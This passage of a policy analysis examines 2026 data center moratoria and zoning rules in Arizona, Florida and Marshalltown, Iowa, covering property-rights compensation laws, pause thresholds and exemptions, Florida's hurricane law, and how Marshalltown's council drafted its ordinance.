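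On December 1, the council split 3-3, with one member not voting, on a motion that would have required TMR to follow future changes to the data center rules as well. The council agreed to return to the deal on December 15. Staff had not yet discussed the condition with TMR. Proposition 207 lets an owner give up claims over future rules by agreement, so the town can legally ask for this condition. Without it, the terms for those 93 acres would stay fixed unless both sides agreed to change them, even if the town later learned that its noise limits were too weak.

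### Whether a temporary pause triggers the law

In September 2026, Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, adopted a 120-day pause on data center projects. The vote was narrow, and the county cited public health concerns and the need to revise its zoning code, according to Cree, in *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*. (Project Blue, a large data center on county land that Tucson declined to annex in 2025, aims to finish in 2028, as Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports.)

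The moratorium's length matches the 120-day limit in state law. Arizona's moratorium statutes for cities (section 9-463.06) and counties (section 11-833) both set that limit and require notice, a hearing and written findings. A city or county can extend a moratorium by up to 120 days at a time if it shows that the problem remains and that it is making reasonable progress. The statutes are mainly meant for shortages of public facilities such as water, sewers and streets. For a moratorium on other grounds, the government must show a compelling need, so a county that relies on public health could face a challenge under the moratorium statute even without a Proposition 207 claim.

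Proposition 207 has no exception for temporary laws. A pause is an ordinance or resolution that regulates the use of land, so an owner who could have built a data center by right has a reasonable argument that the act applies. That argument is hard to use because an owner can sue only if the law still applies more than 90 days after the demand. Under a 120-day pause, the owner would have to send the demand within the first month. A pause of 90 days or less would end before anyone could sue, although an extension would give owners more time.

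The loss would also be fairly small. At a discount rate of 8 percent, delaying a $40 million sale by 120 days costs the owner about $1 million, or 2.5 percent. An owner could ask for more by arguing that the pause lowers the price immediately because buyers expect stricter rules to follow. The county would reply that the pause doesn't change the permanent rules and that the owner can make a separate claim if those rules reduce the land's value. The county's argument seems stronger, but under the act the loss depends on what buyers would pay on the day of enactment, and buyers take the rules they expect into account.

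Pima County could also rely on the health and safety exemption. After *Sedona Grand* it would need evidence, which is awkward because the county wants the pause so it can study the subject. It could use findings from other places on generators, noise and battery fires. Even if the exemption failed, the pause would be a much smaller financial risk than the permanent rules that follow.

### Statewide proposals and the tax-break freeze

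Attorney General Kris Mayes can't impose a pause on new data centers herself, but she wants the legislature to stop their approval and construction, especially for hyperscale AI projects, until Arizona has a plan for managing them. *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers* (Williams, 2026) reported her call on September 1, two months before she won reelection.

The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers* cites double-digit rate increases requested by two large utilities, partly to serve data centers, and a federal cut of almost 30 percent to the state's Colorado River supply. Air cooling saves water, but Mayes also cited an Arizona State University study that found data centers can warm nearby areas by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit. Extreme heat kills hundreds of people in Phoenix in a bad summer, so this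 warming is a much better argument there under the health and safety exemption than power bills are. It would support a rule about waste heat near homes more easily than a statewide halt.

Proposition 207 applies to the state as well as to cities, so a statewide pause could be expensive. If a one-year pause delayed 100 by-right sites worth $40 million each, the loss at 8 percent a year would be about $3 million per site, or $300 million in total. The actual loss could be much lower, since many planned projects may have vested rights or still need a rezoning. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown*, an Arizona Republic article from November 18, describes the same obstacle.

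Democrats will control the legislature from January, but they can't exempt data centers from the act by a simple majority vote. Arizona's constitution bars lawmakers from repealing a law that voters passed. They can amend one only with a three-fourths vote in each chamber, and only to further the law's purpose, which an exemption probably wouldn't do. A simple majority could ask voters to change the act, but the public vote would normally have to wait until November 2028.

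Democratic leaders also haven't settled on what they want. Priya Sundareshan, the incoming Senate president, told Boan that a moratorium "may well be one way to go" while lawmakers work out requirements for water and energy. Governor Katie Hobbs' spokesperson emphasized limiting energy costs and water use and making the freeze on tax breaks permanent. Mayes also plans to use nuisance law aggressively against data centers and other industrial water users that harm their neighbors. A nuisance suit shouldn't trigger compensation, because it enforces existing law instead of creating a new land use law, but she would have to prove the harm at each site.

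The legislature could also halt new grid connections, like the halt in Texas, instead of restricting land. Such a halt directly regulates utilities, so the state could argue that it falls under the exemption for laws that don't directly regulate an owner's land. Landowners would probably reply that a data center site without power is worth no more than one where the state bans data centers.

The tax-break freeze avoids the Proposition 207 problem because it doesn't regulate land. For three years from July 1, 2026, Arizona is accepting no new applications or renewals for its data center sales tax exemption. ABC15's *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers* reports that Hobbs had wanted to repeal the exemption, which she voted for as a state senator in 2013, but accepted the freeze as a budget compromise. She said that week, "Nobody's talking about a moratorium on data centers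 themselves."

Governor Katie Hobbs's office expects the freeze on new data center tax exemptions to save about $57 million, which would help pay for childcare, food aid and rural hospitals, according to Iversen's *Katie Hobbs* (2026). Developers can still build without the exemption, and those that already have it keep it for now, including the 107 whose applications the state approved just before the freeze. The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Data Center Tax Break Cost Hits Record $56M* (2026) puts the exemption's cost this year at $56 million, 40 percent more than last year.

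## Which projects a pause exempts: Auburndale and other Florida cases

In mid-November 2026, the city commission in Auburndale, Florida, was considering a one-year pause on data centers. Hundreds of residents had come to city meetings to oppose a proposed 350 MW data center, but the pause wouldn't apply to it. Whether a pause stops the project that caused the protest depends on the pause's size threshold, definition of a data center, treatment of expansions and cut-off for projects already under way. Florida's local governments have made quite different choices on these points, within limits set by state law.

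### How the wording determines coverage

Most pauses apply only above a certain size, which some places measure in megawatts and others in square feet. Lakeland, Auburndale's larger neighbor, chose 50 MW. Savannah drafted its ordinance with a 10 MW threshold. In Mattoon, Illinois, the pause covers new data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, and extends 1.5 miles outside the city limits, according to the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Groton, Connecticut, set its threshold at 5,000 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's advocacy guide, *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. The town later banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet.

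Officials can check floor area from a site plan, but it's a poor guide to how much power a building will use. Power demand in megawatts is closer to what residents worry about, but the city has to rely on the developer's forecast. A 40 MW, 150,000-square-foot data center would fall under the pause in Savannah or Mattoon but not in Lakeland. A developer can also design a project to stay just below the threshold, or split it between neighboring parcels unless the ordinance counts all phases together.

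A pause with a low threshold can cover data centers that nobody is protesting, such as one serving a hospital. Pasco County, north of Tampa, tried to avoid this. Planning director David Engel wanted to distinguish smaller data centers that support local business from hyperscale ones. His example was Speros, a planned 16-million-square-foot biotech campus that will need some computing of its own. Under the draft, the county board could still approve a project like that, according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Pasco hits pause on data centers* (2026). Such an exception is sensible, but a developer who doesn't get one may claim unfair treatment. Savannah's draft reduces that risk by setting objective criteria for exceptions.

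Defining data centers by their connection to AI is riskier, even though many residents object specifically to AI data centers. The same kind of building can house computers that run AI or computers that store medical records, and a new tenant can change its use without altering the building. A definition based on power demand is much harder to evade.

The definition also has to cover existing buildings, because a pause on "construction" might not stop a developer from filling an old warehouse with computers. Savannah's draft prohibits converting warehouses and other industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more to data centers. Auburndale's dispute is about this kind of conversion.

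Whether a pause covers expansions matters most for projects built in phases. The pauses in Milwaukee and Minneapolis covered expanded data centers as well as new ones. If a pause covers only new data centers, a company that has opened a small first phase may be able to keep adding to it.

Whether a pause stops a project depends most often on the cut-off, the stage the project must have reached to be exempt. A city can exempt every project with the right zoning, every project with a pending application, or only those with building permits. Choosing a later stage stops more projects and makes a lawsuit over vested rights more likely.

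### Two warehouses in Auburndale

The Auburndale Technology Center would occupy two existing warehouses on a 75-acre industrial site on Pace Road, near Interstate 4 and Florida Polytechnic University. It would need about 350 MW at first and possibly 700 MW later, according to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026). Drawing 350 MW all year, it would use about 3.1 million MWh, as much as 280,000 to 310,000 average American homes. That is roughly the number of households in Polk County, where Auburndale is.

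The project had most of its land use approvals long before the protests. The city annexed the property in 2023 and approved it that December for industrial development, with permitted uses that allow a data center. Construction of the first two buildings began in early 2024. Pace Road DC Development, LLC, bought the property in December 2025 and submitted plans in November 2026 to convert the interiors.

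Plans for a data center in the area were at least 18 months old by then. In May 2025, a broker's listing on CommercialCafe, *Central Florida Data Center Campus*, advertised a 350 MW campus for "hyperscalers and major operators" on 140 acres on Pace Road. The road and capacity match the current project's, but the acreage doesn't, so the listing may describe an earlier or larger version of it.

The developer estimates that the site would use 4,665 gallons of water a day, about as much as 16 households. At the average rate for American data centers in 2023, a 350 MW site running at full power would use around 800,000 gallons a day. The estimate is therefore believable only if the site cools with air or recirculates nearly all its water. Residents would have better protection if the city wrote the figure into a binding agreement.

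The developer also promises permanent jobs and $1 billion in new tax revenue for Auburndale over 15 years, or about $67 million a year. Two warehouses can't produce that much. Florida's constitution generally caps a city's property tax at 1 percent of taxable value, so raising the money from property tax alone would take an average of $6.7 billion in taxable property, even at the maximum rate. Taxes on electricity could supply part of the revenue. Most of the property value would have to be computing equipment, which loses value quickly, so tenants would need to fill the buildings with expensive machines and replace them regularly.

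On November 10, hundreds of people packed a public workshop, where residents and local leaders challenged the developers over power and water (Kveglis, 2026, *Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand, water use*). By the next day, more than 1,000 residents had mobilized against the project, according to Bayron (2026, *Could tech giants eye Florida for data centers after midterms?*). Some feared that restrictions elsewhere would push large projects into Florida. At a commission meeting on November 16, residents also raised concerns about noise and the site's proximity to schools and homes.

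The reported reason for exempting the project is that its existing zoning allows a data center. But a pause can also stop projects that zoning already allows, as Denver's did for those without permits. Auburndale could write a pause that stops the conversion if the city hasn't yet issued a building permit for it.

Such a pause would invite a lawsuit, and the company would have a reasonable case. Florida courts can stop a city from applying new rules to an owner who relied in good faith on an official act and spent heavily because of it. The company could point to the 2023 approval, its purchase of the site and whatever it has spent on the conversion. The city could reply that buying land because of its zoning doesn't normally create a right to keep that zoning, and that the earlier owner built the shells as warehouses. Exempting the project avoids this dispute but gives up the city's best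 chance to review a 350 MW data center under new rules.

Opponents have sought help from the state government. James Fishback, who ran unsuccessfully for the Republican nomination for governor, addressed the commission on November 16. He called on Governor-elect Byron Donalds, also a Republican, to oppose the project publicly and use his full regulatory authority to stop it once in office. After winning the election, Donalds had repeated a campaign promise: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center."

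It's unclear how that promise applies to Auburndale. The city's elected officials approved the zoning in 2023, but most of the residents who turned out in 2026 seem to oppose the project. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that the crowds were a pretty good sign that most residents didn't want it. He also thought the earlier approvals might make the project difficult to stop, and that the owners might sue if officials tried. The permits the project still needs could give opponents another way to stop it. A governor can influence state permits, such as those for generator exhaust, but state agencies must apply their own rules and can't refuse a permit just because a project is unpopular.

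The city's best compromise could be a narrower exemption, with the commission exempting only the first 350 MW and applying the pause to any expansion beyond it. The company would keep the project it has submitted, and the city could set conditions on the second half. Whether this would work depends on how much capacity the November plans cover.

### Why Lakeland's pause stopped more

Lakeland's protests began over Project Swan, a 600,000-square-foot data center that a developer proposed for 60.5 acres of undeveloped land in the west of the city. *Hyperscale data center proposed for Lakeland* (Glover, 2026) describes plans for three data center buildings, stormwater ponds and an electrical substation. Unlike the Auburndale project, Swan still needed the city to annex and zone its land, so the commission could refuse it without taking away any right the developer already had.

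The developer withdrew from a city review meeting after staff gave it a long list of comments and questions, and opponents began calling for a moratorium, as Tampa Bay 28's *After backlash over Project Swan, some call for data center moratorium* reports. On August 3, commissioners voted 4-3 for a one-year pause. It took effect immediately and bars the city from accepting or reviewing applications, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

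Lakeland's city attorney, Palmer Davis, took the 50 MW threshold from a new state law, Senate Bill 484, which defines a large-scale data center as one with an expected peak load of at least 50 MW. WUSF (2026) reports that Davis also proposed, out of fairness, covering any other business that wanted more than 50 MW. The broader coverage makes it harder for a data center developer to claim that the city singled out its industry. It also had little effect on the city, which had no customers of either kind.

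LkldNow's *Data center moratorium draws crowd and Lakeland revises hearing dates* reports that Tyler Lohmiller of Ryan Companies, the developer of Project Swan, told commissioners at a July hearing, "It's not an AI data center." Lakeland's definition doesn't depend on whether that is true. To stay under 50 MW, a 600,000-square-foot data center would have to use less than about 83 watts per square foot. Many modern data centers use more, but a lightly loaded one could use less. The threshold could therefore exempt the project that led to the pause, although the developer would still need annexation and zoning.

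### Other Florida pauses

Pasco County enacted its one-year pause on July 14 (Arradondo, *Florida data center freeze*, 2026). Engel wanted to define a large data center before the county allowed any (WUSF, *A one-year moratorium may be coming for data centers in Pasco County*, 2026).

On September 24, Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approved a one-year pause on new hyperscale AI data centers (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). On December 1, commissioners in Orange County, which includes Orlando, considered a 12-month pause on new data center applications (WFTV, 2026, *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County*).

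Citrus County's pause covers only rezoning applications, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*. The developer of a contested project there later withdrew it (Espy 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*). A rezoning pause works where data centers would go on farmland or in other districts that don't allow them, but it doesn't affect sites that already have the right zoning.

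DeSoto County, farther south, also adopted a one-year pause but exempted the 800-acre project that residents were protesting. Commissioner J.C. Deriso said the commission had lost trust because of the dispute, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County approves data center moratorium*. The pause seems unlikely to restore much of that trust, since it doesn't apply to the disputed project.

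North Port, on the Gulf coast, by contrast, would apply its pause to a pending project. On August 31, its commission voted 4-1 at first reading for an 18-month pause that would also block final approval of a pending 896,000-square-foot data center. The sole opponent, Demetrius Petrow, thought the measure didn't go far enough against that project (Doleatto, 2026, *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*). Staff could keep reviewing the application during the pause, so the developer would lose less time if the city eventually approved it.

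The table compares how these kinds of pause would treat the Auburndale project and Project Swan, leaving aside any claim of vested rights.

| What the pause stops | Example | Auburndale project, with zoning and plans submitted | Project Swan, without annexation or zoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning applications | Citrus County | Can proceed | Stopped |
| New applications, with pending projects exempt | DeSoto County | Can proceed if the November plans count as pending | Stopped unless it also counts as pending |
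| Accepting or reviewing applications above 50 MW | Lakeland | Stopped if it still needs city review | Stopped if it needs at least 50 MW |
| New applications and final approval of a pending project | North Port | Stopped if it still needs final approval | Stopped |

In Martin County, on the Atlantic coast, the council of Indiantown, a village of several thousand people, voted 4-1 against a pause on September 2 because it first wanted language that would survive a lawsuit (Garcia, 2026, *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects*). The county commission adopted a one-year pause by 4-0 on October 27 (Sutton, 2026, *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*). County zoning normally stops at municipal boundaries, so the county's pause probably doesn't cover Indiantown. Waiting for better wording may help the village avoid an expensive legal mistake,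 but its old rules stay in force in the meantime.

### The hurricane law

Indiantown had good reason to worry. In 2025, Florida's legislature passed Senate Bill 180, mainly to help people rebuild after hurricanes. One section applies to every county listed in the federal disaster declarations for hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, and to the cities in those counties. Together, the declarations cover the whole state.

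Until October 1, 2027, the section bars local governments from adopting a moratorium on building or rebuilding property that those hurricanes damaged. Until then, they also can't make their land development regulations or comprehensive plans, which guide long-term growth, "more restrictive or burdensome," or adopt more burdensome procedures for reviewing site plans and permits. The section applies retroactively to August 2024, and any rule that violates it is void from the start. Residents and business owners can sue to enforce it.

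The ban on moratoria covers only damaged property, so a city can argue that the legislature left it free to pause data centers on undamaged land. A developer can answer that refusing to process an application is about as burdensome as a review procedure can be. Both readings are plausible, and the developer's would threaten nearly every data center pause in Florida.

North Port tried to comply by exempting any property "impacted" by the three hurricanes, according to WGCU's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* (2026). That could be broader than the statute, which refers to damaged property. Because all three storms affected the city, a developer could argue that almost any parcel qualifies. Commissioner David Duval asked whether the pending data center would be exempt, and when the city attorney said he didn't know, Duval asked how the commission could vote without knowing. The city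 could reduce the problem by using the word "damaged" and requiring owners to document the damage.

Permanent rules could be even harder to defend than pauses. A new setback or noise limit for data centers is plainly a more restrictive land regulation, which Senate Bill 180 would bar unless another law permits it. The one-year pauses in Pasco, Lakeland and Palm Beach County all end before October 1, 2027. If the bill applies, those governments would have to let their pauses expire, extend them or adopt new rules that a developer could quickly challenge. It would also be harder for Auburndale to remove data centers from the uses it allowed on Pace Road.

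In 2025, the state's commerce department rejected Orange County's new growth plan and zoning code, Vision 2050, as too restrictive under the law. About two dozen cities and counties sued that September to overturn the law, and its Senate sponsor, Nick DiCeglie, later proposed narrowing it. North Port was still writing exemptions to comply with the law in August 2026.

Florida's property rights law, the Bert Harris Act of 1995, also gives local governments a reason to keep pauses short. It requires compensation for government actions that "inordinately burden" an owner's land. The law is much less generous to owners than Arizona's Proposition 207 and generally excludes temporary effects, but a restriction on development that lasts more than a year may qualify. This probably helps explain why so many Florida pauses last exactly one year. North Port's 18-month pause would carry more risk, especially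 because it would affect a project already under review.

### What the 2026 state law adds

Senate Bill 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2026, may restore some local power over data centers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in February that the bill would preserve local control over planning and land development rules for very large electricity customers and have the state's Public Service Commission set baseline electricity terms for them. The Senate bill used a 50 MW threshold, while a competing House bill used 25 MW.

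A city could argue that this newer and more specific law overrides Senate Bill 180 for large data centers. A developer could reply that the law preserves cities' existing powers without adding to them, so the hurricane restrictions still apply. The city's argument seems better, because preserving local control would accomplish little if cities couldn't tighten their rules. But it would help only with projects above the law's 50 MW threshold. A city that sets its own threshold at 10 MW, as Savannah's draft does, couldn't use this argument to defend its rules for data centers between 10 and 50 MW.

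Reports differ on what else the law does. Before DeSantis signed the bill, FOX 13 Tampa Bay reported that it would keep data centers away from homes and schools and require disclosure of documents companies submit to local governments. A rule about homes and schools could help Auburndale's residents more than the city's pause, but only if it applies to buildings already approved.

Suncoast Searchlight reported after the law passed that it lets developers ask local governments to keep their initial plans confidential for up to 12 months. Because of its timing, this report is probably a better guide to secrecy under the final law than the earlier one. A developer could use those months to buy land and prepare an application, then file before residents know enough to ask for a pause. If the commission then passed a pause that exempted pending applications, it would not apply to the project.

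## Writing permanent rules before the pause ends: Marshalltown, Iowa

Marshalltown, a city of about 27,000 people northeast of Des Moines, planned to write its data center rules during a four-month pause. On November 23, 2026, the day the pause was due to expire, the main ordinance still needed two votes. The city council approved it in the first of those votes that day and unanimously extended the pause to January 22, 2027, according to Times-Republican's *Council passes second reading of data center zoning ordinance* (2026). The council also rejected a limit on data center size and removed two areas where developers could have built smaller data centers by right. As of early December, the ordinance still awaited its final vote.

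### From a rejected pause to an adopted one

Marshalltown's old zoning code didn't mention data centers. Clayton Ender, the city's zoning administrator, said he would treat one as a "major utility," which the code neither permitted outright nor prohibited in any district, so a developer could seek a special use permit anywhere in the city. A five-member Board of Adjustment decides on those permits. The council would have had a vote only if the developer wanted financial incentives, an annexation or a rezoning. Times-Republican's *P&Z Commission kicks off discussion on timeline for data center rules* (2026) adds that the code had no limits on water or power use and no specific setbacks for data centers. It did limit night-time noise to 50 decibels.

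Council member Marco Yepez-Gomez proposed a six-month pause on June 22 because companies had been asking about sites since March. The council rejected it 4-3 and asked staff to work with the chamber of commerce, which handles economic development for the city, on agreements with individual data center companies (Times-Republican's *Council votes down data center moratorium* (2026)). The city's lawyers then found that the city had no legal mechanism for requiring such agreements and that a court might consider them "arbitrary and capricious." Three weeks after rejecting the six-month pause, the council backed a four-month one 5-2 (Times-Republican's *Marshalltown city council reverses course, OKs four-month data center moratorium* (2026)).

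The lawyers also advised adopting the pause as an ordinance so that the city could enforce it. In Iowa, an ordinance normally needs three readings and takes effect only once the city publishes it. The council can skip the later readings by a three-fourths vote, which takes six of Marshalltown's seven council members.

Maharry (2026) reports in *Marshalltown city council passes first reading of data center moratorium* that on August 10 the council fell short of the six votes it needed to skip the remaining readings. Gary Thompson supported the pause but voted against skipping them because he wanted residents to have another chance to speak. Mayor Mike Ladehoff warned that a developer could apply in the meantime. Thompson trusted the Board of Adjustment to refuse the application, but the mayor replied that the board had to follow the ordinances already in force. The mayor was right about the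 law, though no developer applied before the pause took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Council rejects a six-month pause | 4-3 |
| July 13 | Council backs a four-month pause | 5-2 |
| July 27 | Council schedules a hearing on it | 5-2 |
| August 6 | Planning and Zoning Commission recommends it | 6-0 |
| August 10 | Council passes the first reading | 6-1 |
| August 10 | Council tries to skip the other readings | 4-3, with six votes needed |
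| August 24 | Council passes the second reading | 5-1 |
| August 24 | Council skips the third reading | 6-0 |
| November 23 | Council extends the pause by 60 days | Unanimous |

The pause took effect on August 27, when the local newspaper published it. But the city had counted the four months from July 13, so 45 of the pause's 133 days passed before the city could enforce it. *City council passes second and third readings of data center moratorium* (Maharry, 2026) reports that residents questioned whether this was legal and that the pause was nicknamed "Schrodinger's Moratorium." Ender said he had believed the July vote was enough.

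Jeff Schneider, the council's most consistent opponent of a pause, argued that the city could lose badly needed revenue. He roughly estimated in the Times-Republican's *Data center deja vu* (2026) that each $1 billion of development would bring about $1 million a year to the city, $1 million to the schools, $400,000 to the county and $200,000 to the community college. Amir Atefi, chief executive of the developer Swarm Systems, told the council on August 24 that a $345 million data center would generate about $3 million a year in property tax, compared with about $900,000 at Schneider's rate. The council shouldn't rely on either figure without an assessor's estimate.

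Atefi wants to buy 21 acres of city land in the Edgewood Industrial Park, near the JBS meatpacking plant, for a one-story, 125,000-square-foot building. He supported the pause and asked only for an option on the land so he could study the site. Thompson objected that even discussing land for a data center violated the spirit of the pause. In February 2024, the council unanimously agreed to sell about 7.6 acres in the same park to another data center company, Boost Run. Nobody commented at the time, and the project never happened.

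### A schedule with no room for delay

In July, Ender gave the Planning and Zoning Commission a schedule that put the new ordinance's third reading on November 23, the day the pause would end. The city would then have needed to publish the ordinance, which had taken three days when it adopted the pause. Even if the city had kept to this schedule, the pause would probably have ended shortly before the new rules took effect.

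The commission began discussing the rules on August 6, right after recommending the pause. More than 100 people attended a public roundtable on August 27, according to Bradstream (2026). Annie Grieshop, a resident who spoke at many of the meetings, wrote in *A summary of the P&Z Community Roundtable* (2026) that each participant received three sheets for concerns and comments, though the difference between them was unclear. Ender presented a first draft in September (Times-Republican, *P&Z Commission discusses initial draft of proposed data center regulations*, 2026). In October, the commission met twice in less than a week to settle its recommendations, including whether to extend the pause (Times-Republican, *P&Z Commission sends final data center recommendations on to city council*, 2026).

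On October 26, after more than two hours of discussion, the council unanimously postponed the main ordinance's first reading until November 9, according to the Times-Republican's *Council considers data center regulations, proposed amendments* (2026). With meetings two weeks apart, the third reading could no longer take place before the pause expired unless six members agreed to skip a reading or the council called an extra meeting.

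The council also voted down two amendments on water and cooling that night (Times-Republican's *Council debates, narrowly approves proposed data center overlay district* (2026)) and sent a proposal to classify data centers by size back to the commission. At a special meeting on November 3, the commission recommended requiring special use permits for smaller projects than it had previously proposed (Times-Republican's *P&Z Commission recommends lowering special use permit threshold for data center projects* (2026)).

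On November 9, the council rejected amendments on emergency response and community benefits, according to the Times-Republican's *Council votes down emergency response, community benefit amendments for data centers* (2026). Mark Mitchell had proposed the emergency response amendment so that residents would know the fire department was prepared. Fire Chief Christopher Cross replied that the city's fire code already covered the subject and that the department wouldn't need more equipment for a data center fire. Jon Boston, the commission's chairman, said the drafters had tried not to repeat other codes. That is a good reason to leave out a clause if the other code covers the same risk. The council is due to decide on November 23, the last day of the pause, whether to extend it.

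### What the ordinance requires

The ordinance allows data centers only on land zoned General Industrial, whereas the old code let developers apply in any district. The drafts also included an "overlay district," an extra set of rules for selected land within a zone, covering about 680 acres in the Edgewood park and along South 18th Avenue. The overlay would have allowed a one-story data center on less than 40 acres by right. The Times-Republican's *Council narrowly votes to eliminate data center overlay zoning district* (2026) reports that Thompson objected to two standards within the same industrial zone. The overlay failed its third reading 4-3 on November 23.

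Without the overlay, a data center of any size should need a special use permit from the Board of Adjustment. In its two areas, the overlay would have been less strict than the old code, which required such a permit everywhere. Atefi's project, at one story and 21 acres, would have fit the overlay's rules, but he now has to go through a public hearing. But the board still can't refuse a data center just because neighbors dislike it.

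Generators and outdoor cooling equipment must be at least 600 feet from homes and certain public uses, or 300 feet if a noise study shows that the project would still meet the city's noise limits. John Hall, who runs the chamber of commerce, describes two more protections in the Times-Republican's *Marshalltown can get data centers right* (2026). A data center next to a residential neighborhood needs a 100-foot landscaped buffer, and its buildings can't be taller than 35 feet near homes.

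The primary cooling system has to be a closed loop, which recirculates the same water. A developer can add adiabatic cooling, which evaporates water to cool incoming air or fluid, only as a supplement. Companion ordinances would require a connection to city water and ban private wells, so the city could meter all the water a data center uses. Closed loops still need an initial fill and occasional topping off. Atefi said his project would use less than 500,000 gallons a year, or about 1,400 a day.

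Marshalltown could easily supply that much water, but not enough for a large evaporative cooling system. Zach Maxfield, the general manager of the city's water utility, told the commission that the utility couldn't supply any customer with more than 100,000 to 200,000 gallons a day. *P&Z Commission unanimously recommends four-month data center moratorium* (Maharry, 2026) reports that a new treatment plant should add about two million gallons a day by spring 2028. Hall calls the project a six-million-gallon-a-day expansion. Maxfield's two-million figure is safer for planning, since six million may be the new plant's total capacity.

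The city has much less control over power. Boston wanted data centers to connect to the grid and use their own generators only for backup. Kiley Miller of Alliant Energy, the local electric utility, told the commission that data centers pay all of their own costs and that Alliant had frozen its rates through 2029, according to Maharry (2026), in *P&Z Commission recommends approval of comprehensive plan*. The freeze protects customers for now, but residents won't see how new data centers affect base rates until it ends. Alliant sets those rates across its whole service area, subject to review by the Iowa Utilities Commission, so a ban in Marshalltown wouldn't shield residents from costs that data centers elsewhere in Iowa impose on Alliant's system.

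### Why critics say the city weakened the rules

Layne Pieri, who founded a Facebook page supporting a moratorium, reviewed the drafts and concluded that the early ones were "actually pretty good." In the Times-Republican's *What happened to Marshalltown’s data center ordinance?* (2026), Pieri lists protections that later versions dropped or weakened.

The most important was a Master Development Plan. Early drafts required one for data centers larger than 60,000 square feet and for projects with unusual infrastructure demands, such as using 75,000 gallons of water a day for non-domestic purposes. (Linn County, about an hour's drive east, defines a large data center partly as one that uses more than 50 gallons a minute for cooling, or 72,000 a day, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors*.) The developer would have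 had to describe the project at full size, including later phases, and its effects on utilities, roads, emergency services and the environment. The plan would also have required a public hearing.

After an October 8 meeting, the commission moved away from this idea. Commissioners worried about the review's workload and legal limits, and thought a hearing might give residents a "false expectation," presumably about how much power the commission had to stop a project. The concern is fair, but the city could have explained those limits at the hearing and still required the information. The special use permit restores a public hearing, but doesn't by itself require a developer to disclose later phases.

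Early drafts also required a decommissioning plan in which the developer explained who would remove the equipment, secure and restore the site, and pay for the work once the data center closed. Pieri counts this requirement among the lost protections. It would be hard to replace later, because a city can negotiate over closing costs most easily while the company still needs its approval.

Early drafts of the noise rules had numerical limits for C-weighted sound, but the city had removed them by October 8. Those limits would have addressed the low hum that an ordinary noise limit can miss. Sound meters usually use A-weighting, which discounts low frequencies because people hear them less well, while C-weighting counts them almost fully. A 65-decibel hum at 100 hertz registers as about 65 decibels on the C-weighted scale but only about 46 on the A-weighted scale, so it would meet an A-weighted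 limit of 50 decibels.

Pieri's fourth example is cooling. An early draft required water-saving cooling generally and banned systems that continuously draw in water and discharge it after one use. A later draft applied the requirement to the primary system and expressly allowed supplemental adiabatic cooling. Ender acknowledged on October 26 that the city had added this provision at Atefi's request. The provision may still be reasonable, since evaporating some water on hot days can save electricity, and cities routinely ask businesses how proposed rules would affect them. But Atefi wants to build under these rules, and residents had warned since July that people who stood to profit would have too much influence over them.

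Private meetings added to the distrust. Schneider and Greg Nichols accepted invitations to meet with Atefi, while Mitchell declined because he thought questions about data centers should be discussed in public (Times-Republican, 2026). Atefi has said he would never ask anyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Opponents also brought in two council members from Fairfax, a small city affected by construction in neighboring Cedar Rapids, who spoke against data centers and Alliant on November 9 (Times-Republican's *Marshalltown data center debate rages on during latest council meeting* (2026)).

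Hall says the ordinance is not a rubber stamp, pointing to its setbacks, buffers and water rules. He also says good developers will welcome clear standards. Steve Valbracht, a commissioner, worried that overly strict standards could hurt the manufacturers Emerson and Lennox, which have large plants in the city, and lower the value of nearby industrial land.

The later drafts dropped useful protections against noise and abandoned sites, but the council then removed the by-right areas, which had probably been the package's biggest concession to developers.

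### The amendment that failed

Melisa Fonseca's amendment of November 23 would have capped data center floor space at 75,000 square feet per building and at 10 percent of a development's land. She compared this with the local Hy-Vee supermarket, at 71,822 square feet, and Walmart, at 214,000. She said she wanted to "keep the land more land than building."

The amendment would have ruled out Atefi's project as he described it. His building has 125,000 square feet, and 10 percent of 21 acres is about 91,000 square feet. Sue Cahill suggested raising the limit to 100,000 square feet per building, which would still have been too small. Atefi could have divided the project into two buildings, but would have needed nearly 29 acres to keep all 125,000 square feet.

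Nichols argued that a size limit would treat one industry unfairly, since JBS and Lennox have much larger buildings. Schneider thought it would waste land, which is the better objection, because the 10 percent rule would make data centers take up more industrial land for the same amount of computing. But the council had few other ways to limit a project's overall size. Boston himself had said in August that a 500,000-square-foot building wouldn't fit Marshalltown, where the largest building is probably Emerson's, at about 350,000 square feet.

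### What would have happened if the pause had lapsed

If the council hadn't extended the pause, the old code would have applied again from late November. A developer could have sought a special use permit in any district without having to meet the 600-foot separation, landscaped buffer or cooling rules. The project would still have needed a public hearing and the board's approval, so construction wouldn't have started immediately. The greater risk was that an application filed before the new rules took effect might have given the project vested rights. Hall had told the council in August that the chamber was talking to five data center prospects, three of them active.

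The council can't extend the pause by resolution again because its ordinance allows only one extension, of up to 60 days. The council set this limit itself, unlike councils in California or Texas. Any more time would require a new ordinance, which needs three readings unless six members vote to skip some.

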